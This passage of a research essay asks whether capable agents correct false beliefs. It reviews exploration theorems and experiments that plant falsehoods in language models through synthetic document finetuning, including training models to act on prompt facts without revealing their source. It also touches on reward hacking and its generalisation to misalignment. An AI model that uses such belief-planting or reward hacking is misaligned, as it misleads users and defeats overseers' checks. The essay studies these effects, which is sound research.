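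An agent can also get stuck with a false belief without expecting a disaster. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent's initial credence that this change will never happen is one half. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the action will never give a reward rises to 0.99. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so it stops trying. If the action begins to give rewards at step 200, the agent will never find out, and will get half the reward it could.

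### Building agents that explore

An obvious reply is to build agents that explore more than their own expected reward would justify. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) analysed one such method in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent picks an environment at random, with probability equal to its credence in that environment, acts for a while as if certain of being there, and then picks again.

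With the dogmatic prior above, the agent would pick an environment other than hell about one time in a hundred. If the best actions in that environment differ from the policy's, the agent will deviate, and a single reward above 0 will prove that it isn't in hell. Leike and colleagues show that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks toward zero, provided the true environment is among those it considers, but they don't show how fast. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a failure of AIXI and suggests this kind of exploration to alleviate it.

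Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) note in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that exploring by trying a random action now and then fails in general environments, although it may work in ones that don't change. For example, an agent that heated a beam on occasional random nights would not discover that the alloy sags after months of continuous heat, because it would have to keep up one experiment for months to find out.

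But exploration can do irreversible harm. Leike and Hutter warn that one agent with a guarantee of near-optimal behaviour on average must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a general result about agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in every computable environment. If no course of action in such an agent's actual environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction. They count the second outcome as incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could not cause its own destruction could do very little.

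In outline, the agent can never rule out that trying something one more time would bring maximal reward forever, because some computable environment works that way and matches everything the agent has seen so far. To be sure of behaving optimally in that environment too, the agent must keep trying everything, including things that might destroy it. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is 37 percent over 1,000 attempts and less than 0.01 percent over 10,000.

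Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it decides that the risk is too great. One of them made a similar choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he could not settle the question. We would not normally call his decision not to try irrational.

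Their theorem rules out combining safety with guaranteed optimality in every possible environment. It doesn't show that an agent must risk destruction to correct an ordinary mistake. The factory agent can heat a spare beam in an oven without trying everything else. A false belief is harder to correct if it is about the test itself, such as the belief that heating the second alloy releases a deadly gas. The agent must then look for a safer test, such as heating a tiny sample in a sealed chamber.

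Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions, and does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever needs to ask for help. If the mentor is sensible, this should avoid reckless experiments. But it may not expose an error that people share, because a mentor who had read the same handbooks would not heat the second alloy either.

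### How likely training is to produce such beliefs

Leike and Hutter say that we should regard the programming language behind their dogmatic prior as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers spreading an agent's credence over all suitable languages, and finds that this yields the same class of priors as before. Spreading credence this way therefore doesn't by itself exclude a dogmatic prior.

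These theorems don't establish how often training on data would produce a dogmatic prior. A complete dogma seems unlikely to arise from a broad collection of text, because it would have to predict disaster after every departure from one way of acting, and most text describes people who acted in many ways and survived. Exact certainty also seems unlikely, because a language model normally gives every possible next word a probability above zero, although that doesn't ensure it has a good alternative to a false belief.

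Narrower versions are easier to imagine. If everybody heeds a false warning, nobody writes about ignoring it safely. A false assurance is more likely to lead to accidents, which people write reports about. We might therefore expect ordinary text to contain more long-lived false warnings than false assurances. A language model trained on that text would learn the warnings, and an agent built around the model would have a reason not to test them.

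False beliefs about sources may be more common still. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) propose in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that training can teach models which sources to trust. That would usually help. But if the handbooks are right about nearly every other metal, a model that has learned to trust them may give more weight to their one mistake and less to an obscure laboratory that contradicts it.

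A superintelligent agent would have more ways to test such a belief. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent expects any deviation to lead to hell, but an agent wrongly warned about one alloy could still study its crystal structure, calculate how the alloy should behave or watch another factory use it. The false belief will persist only if the agent considers all these methods dangerous, unreliable or not worth the effort. This is less likely for a falsehood with many observable consequences than for an isolated one.

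Researchers could test how much false beliefs hinder their own correction by planting matched pairs of them in agents. One belief in each pair would encourage an action that reveals the truth, such as "this valve is safe to open", and the other would discourage it, such as "opening this valve destroys the machine". The two would be equally well documented, each in its own simulated factory. If the agents corrected the assurances but kept the warnings, and kept them longer when the predicted damage was worse, that would be evidence that the warnings hindered their own correction. The researchers could then add a harmless but indirect way to check, such as a drawing of what lies behind the valve. If more capable agents used the drawing and less capable ones didn't, we would have some reason to expect greater intelligence to weaken this effect.

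Researchers could test how much an agent trusts different sources by asking for its credence in a claim before and after it reads the same measurement from different laboratories. The change in the odds would show how much weight it gave each laboratory. The researchers could then show it each laboratory's record on questions with known answers. If the agent began to give more weight to the accurate laboratories, it could recover from a false belief about its sources. If its weights stayed the same, more reports from those laboratories would probably not help.

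## What language models do with false training data

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligent agent yet, but researchers can train a language model on false text and see what it learns. Some train small models from scratch on text that contradicts itself. Others train a finished model further on documents that all assert the same falsehood.

### Learning from contradictory text

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours the truth when right and wrong answers are equally common. The main collection had 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a solution containing an error. In one version the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Handbooks about an alloy could be wrong in the same two ways, since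 each might contain its own misprint or all might copy one careless measurement.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference for truth by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct solution and a wrong one. This method is biased toward the truth. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It will give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any single wrong one, although the model has only copied the frequencies in its training text.

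To avoid this bias, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

share of the correct solution = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + ... + P(error *N*))

A model that only copies frequencies scores 0.5, however many forms the errors can take. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 0.59. When the comparison included only the error in the training text, the score rose to 0.776, and the correct solution won 87.4 percent of the usual pairwise comparisons. So the model favored correct solutions, but its lead over chance was only a quarter to a third as large as on the other two measures. Three smaller models showed no preference, partly because very small models assign some probability to answers that never appeared in their training text. In a second collection of problems, the preference appeared in models with 12 million parameters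 or more.

When the errors followed a single false rule, the preference for correct solutions disappeared at every size. The correct solution was preferred in 43.5 to 48.8 percent of pairs, and most of the shortfall from 50 percent was because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model preferred the false one in 72 percent of pairs, and at four to one it did so in 90 percent. The pairwise method is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong answer. In the factory story, nearly every handbook repeats the same mistake, so this evidence suggests that training would teach the model that the alloy is safe.

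Language models favor correct solutions more when the errors in their training text disagree with each other. If the text contains four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that copies frequencies will give the correct one a share of 0.2. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 0.36.

Krestnikov also tried errors between these extremes, in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. He scored the correct answer against the same set of about 17 possible errors each time, but varied how he picked errors for the training text. When he picked them at random, the correct answer's share was about 0.55. In another version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined how much to add to the right answer. A model can learn that pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to about 0.44. When the pattern depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn,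 the share was just below 0.5.

It is unclear whether the models in the middle version had moved toward the false answers or had just become less sure of the correct one. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that followed from the pattern. One false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution, was an exception to the main result. It left the correct answer with a share of about 0.56, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He also withdrew an earlier claim that models prefer truth because a true system takes less information to describe. The evidence for that claim had come largely from pairwise comparisons.

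These results bear on claim (a), that training tends to produce accurate world models. They suggest that training filters out errors the model can't predict and has no general tendency to filter out predictable ones. But the models were tiny by current standards, and little else in their training text depended on whether the false rule was right. The same was true of a test in which half the Wikipedia paragraphs had consistent substitutions, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris, and the models showed no preference for the originals. Training the models on atlases, train timetables and weather reports as well might have produced such a preference.

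### Planting a falsehood in a finished model

Finished models have read such things, so they are a better test of whether a planted falsehood can survive among many true beliefs. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is further training of a language model on generated documents written as if a chosen false statement were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant 24 falsehoods, one at a time, in a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They divided the falsehoods into four classes:

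| Class | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Recent event, after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
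| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each falsehood, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model used this description to write and revise about 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents to make the trained model less likely to bring up the falsehood in unrelated conversations.

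The researchers then tested whether the models used the falsehoods as well as repeating them. One falsehood was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery's kitchen and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The last request doesn't mention baking temperatures, but they affect the answer because hotter ovens wear out sooner. The models' answers usually fit the false documents, except when the falsehoods were egregious.

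To test how firmly the models held these beliefs, the researchers told them they had just been trained on something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find errors in a text that contained the falsehood, and had a second AI model argue against it for four turns. The models mostly kept the plausible falsehoods, often defending them with details from the invented documents. By contrast, a model that had only read the falsehood in its instructions often abandoned it when challenged.

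The effects of training on egregious falsehoods depended more on how the researchers tested the model. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to separate true statements from false ones on general subjects. It usually classed the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained specifically to detect planted falsehoods, could pick out most of them in a smaller model. It failed on all the recent events and three of the five earlier ones. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that this probe detected, because the probe might respond to something else about them, such as how surprising the generated documents made them sound.

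### Larger models, longer reasoning and labelled falsehoods

A larger model or one that reasons for longer has more opportunity to notice a conflict. Slocum and colleagues planted six falsehoods in models from several companies, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models believed the falsehoods at least as strongly as the smaller ones did. Belief also increased with capability in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, although the researchers had to train those models on invented conversations instead of documents. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of further training. If so, greater capability helps a model find errors but also helps it absorb whatever somebody teaches it.

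Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's belief in the falsehoods either, even egregious ones. The researchers used four methods to make a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters reason for longer, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. In one case it cited 350°F as common advice for cakes, compared that with the false figure of 450°F, and chose 450°F. Its reasoning switched between the true and false positions in at most 10 percent of cases, and most switches on the more plausible falsehoods were toward the falsehood.

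These tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) because after that the model only repeated itself. That is perhaps two pages of text, whereas an agent running a factory could work on a problem for days. Slocum and colleagues also note that developers may not have trained these models to question their own firm beliefs. Future training might teach this skill, or might leave it out because most tasks don't need it.

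Models learned false claims even from documents labelled as false. In one experiment, each document began with a notice that somebody had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false, and a longer version of the notice listed the untrue claims. When researchers asked, a model easily recognised that it could not trust these documents. Yet training on them implanted plausible falsehoods almost as well as training on documents without the notice, and only egregious falsehoods were implanted less effectively. Training models beforehand on descriptions of this technique, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), did not protect them either.

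The models did avoid the false beliefs when they were trained on conversations whose instructions told them to pretend the falsehood was true. The researchers suspect that this training changed how the models played a part but not what they said in their own voice. So a model's ability to recognise a falsehood need not affect what it learns from one. Training on a document adjusts the model's parameters to make that document more probable, and doesn't require the model to decide first whether the document is true.

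In these experiments, repetition and consistency mattered more than the apparent reliability of the source. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models learned about equally well from each version. A model could still pick up false beliefs about sources over much longer training.

### How the results fit the flat-Earth argument

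If the flat-Earth argument is right, a capable mind will reject falsehoods that are connected to many observations, and may keep isolated ones. The difference between plausible and egregious falsehoods seems consistent with this. Few falsehoods are connected to more observations than the inverse cube law of gravity. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if gravity fell with the cube of distance instead of the square, Earth's pull on the Moon would be 60 times weaker. The Moon, at its current distance, would then take about seven months to orbit the Earth instead of one. A model trained on calendars, tide tables and accounts of space flight has a great deal of evidence against this.

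But the classes sort falsehoods by how implausible they are to begin with, not by how connected they are to other facts. Few other facts depend on whether Dustin Johnson joined LIV Golf, but thousands of articles might state the answer directly. A model could reject a falsehood about it by recalling those articles, without inferring anything. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model assigned to a falsehood predicted fairly well how strongly it would take hold, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation on most measures. They did not measure connectedness separately.

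The claim about Roman concrete is more informative because it resembles the falsehood about the alloy. Methane makes up only about two millionths of the air, so someone who understood concrete well might doubt that concrete could absorb enough methane to repair a crack. The models in these experiments usually accepted subtle falsehoods like this one, either because they could not work out the conflicts with other facts or because they did not try.

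SDF also makes connected falsehoods easier to keep than they would be in the flat-Earth story. Its documents come from a description of a whole false world, which can include explanations for awkward facts. An account of the inverse cube law might explain why the year still has its usual length. A single mistake in a metal handbook would have no such explanations to support it. When the researchers pointed out that a planted falsehood contradicted other facts about the world, the models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept both. This resembles the way the creationists in Yudkowsky's essay protect one false claim by adding others.

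The results on size and reasoning count against the argument more directly. If models were working out the consequences of what they believed, larger models and models that reasoned longer should have believed at least the egregious falsehoods less firmly. In these tests, they did not. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that none of the models was as capable as they have in mind. That reply is consistent with their argument, but the trend so far still doesn't support their prediction. A better test would use falsehoods that the original model finds equally implausible but that differ in how many other facts depend on them.

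### Teaching a model to believe its instructions

Ordinary SDF requires a separate round of training for each set of falsehoods. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its instructions. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects, with up to 500 documents about each. Each training example put a fact in the marked part, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. They then tested the model on false facts that were not in the training data.

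A response counted as belief only if the model acted on a fact from its instructions and never mentioned, even in its reasoning, that the fact came from them. On simple questions, the belief rate for a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the instructions stated that Apple was founded in 1995, the trained model calculated that the company was 28 years old and presented the founding date as its own knowledge.

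The starting rate is low partly because of how the original model talked about the facts. In a smaller trial, it went along with 30 percent of the falsehoods, but in most of those cases it mentioned where it had read them. The 0.86 was measured on new facts from the same generator as the training facts. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was about 0.6 on falsehoods from two public collections, compared with 0.76 on the generated ones.

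To challenge these beliefs, a user first asked the model whether it was sure, then claimed that authoritative references contradicted the falsehood. Models with the falsehood in their instructions gave in more often than models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained on it with ordinary SDF. Egregious falsehoods were again among the hardest to maintain.

A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, gave a different result. It acted on the falsehoods about 90 percent of the time, but it did so without mentioning its instructions at most 20 percent of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the marked text rather than believing it. They expect more capable models might be harder to convince, because such models have firmer knowledge and notice conflicts better. One larger model can't establish a trend, especially since ordinary SDF worked at least as well in larger models.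 But a model may question a claim in the text it is reading more easily than one it has already learned in training.

### What else the training changes

If a planted falsehood made a model worse at other things, that would support the view that accurate beliefs depend on each other. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) has side effects, but many of them seem to come from the training method rather than from the falsehood.

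Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe using SDF at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. After the training, one model with about 120 billion parameters ended 2 to 10 percent of its responses in gibberish, while another had almost no such problem. They suspect that training on plain documents made models lose the ability to end a reply. They also measured somewhat lower scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction following.

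In a comment on their post, another researcher reported that his team had avoided this loss by planting the beliefs before the stage of training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The resulting model, also with about 120 billion parameters, acted on the planted information and was as capable as a model without it. This is an informal report of unpublished work. If it is correct, a false belief can survive later training without noticeably weakening the model's other abilities.

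Ordinary SDF also had a side effect that is harder to dismiss. It made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, even though their scores on three general tests of ability did not change. Sutradhar and Roger found this by asking models whether various things were real, including famous fictional ones like Hogwarts and names the researchers had just invented. Planting a falsehood may therefore make a model more confused in general about what exists. But any large set of invented documents might have this effect, even if their main claim were true.

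SDF also leaves traces that might help a model detect that it was used. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports that SDF shifts a model's internal activity toward the planted subject, and that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text can reduce this effect. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained without such precautions could sometimes name the planted subject when told that they had recently learned something false, but named it about as often when told that they had learned something true. The models had noticed that the subject was prominent but had not concluded that the claim was wrong. An agent that knew about SDF might draw that conclusion.

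The most worrying side effect is on what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. Earlier research had found that models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate reward hacking with being a bad sort of AI. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this association with training documents that described reward hacking as acceptable.

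Afterwards, the models spoke favourably of reward hacking, but they still became broadly misaligned when they learned to do it. Telling the models instead, during that later training, that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that SDF predictably affects later learning when it adds a new association, but works poorly and unpredictably when it has to override an old one. Although the belief in this case was about what is acceptable rather than a plain fact, the result shows that a model can pass a test of what it believes while an older association continues to guide what it learns.

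### Why belief is hard to establish

When a model says that cakes bake at 450°F, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may believe the claim. It may be playing a character who believes it, or following what it takes to be an instruction. Or training may have given it a fixed response to questions about cakes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses these possibilities because identifying a lie requires knowing what the speaker believes.

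Smith and colleagues compare the last possibility to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to change the situation and see whether the dog adapts. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it is probably repeating a habit. Researchers can test models in the same way by altering the prompt, although Smith and colleagues warn that this can also change what a model believes. If a model gives the true answer after a researcher tells it that its training was false, it may have revealed what it believed all along, changed its mind or started to play the role of a sceptic.

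Slocum and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. They surrounded their questions with provocative distractions, which often disrupt a shallow habit, but the models still gave the false answers. They also compared the SDF-trained models with a model they had told to pretend that the false claims were true. The pretending model gave false answers to ordinary questions, but often dropped the pretence when told to examine its own reasoning. The answers about bakery budgets are harder to explain as a habit, since the question didn't mention baking temperatures.

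Even so, their scores rely on another AI model to judge whether each answer fits the true world or the false one, and they exclude answers the judge rated ambiguous. A model that hedged more after SDF might therefore seem more certain than it was.

Looking inside a model avoids some of these problems. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity partway through its calculations into the words that the activity makes more likely. They found that words such as "false" and "mistaken" were much more common when the original model processed a falsehood from its instructions than when the trained model processed one. The trained model processed falsehoods much as it did true statements, which suggests that it wasn't internally marking them as false. But a model might represent doubt in some other way, so this result doesn't prove that the trained model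 believed the falsehoods.

Training can also make the evidence less reliable. In a second stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on a false fact without mentioning its instructions. The belief rate rose, but it measures almost exactly what was rewarded. A model could earn the reward by learning not to mention where it had read the fact. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this makes their evaluations harder to trust.

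The most important question for predicting what an agent will do may be whether the planted belief affects its choices. Højmark and Scheurer found that their models could answer direct questions about the planted information but often failed to use it when a task called for it. They got better results by writing documents that closely matched the task. If an agent's answers and choices differ in this way, a developer who asks the factory agent about the alloy may learn little about which metal it will buy. Smolin and Wilder found closer agreement between answers and decisions, but they did not study recently planted beliefs.

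### Whether models look for evidence

In most SDF tests, a researcher asks a question and the model answers, but the model has no goal that a wrong answer would harm. The results are therefore much more relevant to claim (a), about what training produces, than to claim (b), about whether a goal-directed agent has reason to improve its world model. A model that repeats a falsehood through four turns of argument may have no use for the truth about that subject.

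Slocum and colleagues came closer to giving models a reason to reject the falsehood by putting them in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, which developers train these models to avoid. With subtle falsehoods and those about earlier events, the model that was only pretending to believe them usually stopped, but the SDF model kept giving the false answer. This is good evidence that the SDF model was not pretending. It is weak evidence about claim (b), because the model had no way to check whether its answer was true. A person who sincerely believed that the wrong dose of a medicine was correct would also give it in an emergency, out of concern for the patient.

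In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues gave the model evidence. They had it play an imaginary agent and wrote the beginning of its response, in which it searched the web and found a detailed account of the truth. The model's belief in the falsehood fell sharply. This worked much better than asking it to reflect or pointing out contradictions, so an agent can still correct a planted falsehood once it sees good evidence.

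That result calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers wrote the search into the response, so the model didn't initiate it. And when they gave the original model search results that supported the falsehood, it often accepted those too, to about the same extent for most classes of falsehood. The models seemed to accept whatever detailed document they were given. An agent like that would correct its error about the alloy if it searched and found an accurate test report, but another copy of the mistaken handbook would confirm the error. This bears on claim (c), about whether an attempt to improve a world model will succeed.

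In one published example, Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe a false theory, credited to an invented researcher, that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. They then asked it to improve a trading program and described several tools, including a database of academic papers and a way to test strategies on past market data. The model planned to build the theory into the program and cited the invented research as its foundation. Its plan never mentioned the database, where it might have found that the research didn't exist.

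The plan included a test on past data, which could have shown that the theory didn't help. The model would then have found evidence against its belief while trying to make money, much as the factory agent might learn about the alloy from a sticking door. But the model only wrote a plan and some code, and nobody ran the test. We also can't tell from a single example how often models would investigate. And if the model was nearly certain of the theory, searching for the paper might have seemed pointless to it, so the fact that it didn't search would not show that it had no motive to be accurate.

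### An experiment that would test the motive

To test claim (b), researchers would have to plant a false belief in an agent, give it a goal that the belief hinders, and let it check the belief using some of its resources. They could build a simulated factory and use SDF to convince a model that the alloy is safe. The documents should leave out invented explanations for sagging beams, and the researchers should plant the belief early enough in training that it guides the model's decisions as well as its answers.

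They would also need to know how confident the agent was. They could ask separate copies of the model for their credence, so that the question didn't make the agent suspicious. Suppose the copies give an average of 0.99. With the payoffs used earlier for high and low heat, a perfect test of the alloy is then worth 3.4 to the agent. The researchers could vary the price of the test and what depends on it:

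| What the factory does | Value of the test to the agent | Price of the test | What an agent that seeks accuracy for its goal should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one furnace | 3.4 | 1 | Buy it |
| Runs one furnace | 3.4 | 10 | Refuse it |
| Runs one furnace, with all payoffs ten times larger | 34 | 10 | Buy it |
| Makes shelving and never heats anything | 0 | 1 | Refuse it |

An agent that bought the test in all four cases would probably be following a habit of checking, which its developers might have rewarded in training. It might also have realised it was in an experiment and tried to look careful. If it never bought the test, that would be evidence against claim (b) for that agent, provided it understood the payoffs and could act on them in other decisions. If it bought the test only in the first and third cases, that would be strong evidence that it wanted the information to pursue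 its goal.

The researchers should repeat this with different goals, such as using as little fuel as possible or finishing an order by a deadline, because the convergence thesis is about agents with different goals. They should also use models of different abilities. If more capable models came closer to the pattern in the table, whatever their goal, that would support Omohundro's prediction that agents become more rational as they grow more capable.

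Another group of agents should be equally confident of a true belief, about an alloy that really is safe in the simulation. Both groups have the same reason to test, by Good's theorem. If the agents with the false belief bought more tests than the others at the same stated credence, they would probably have some doubt that their answers didn't reveal. That doubt might come from everything else they know about metals, as the flat-Earth argument suggests.
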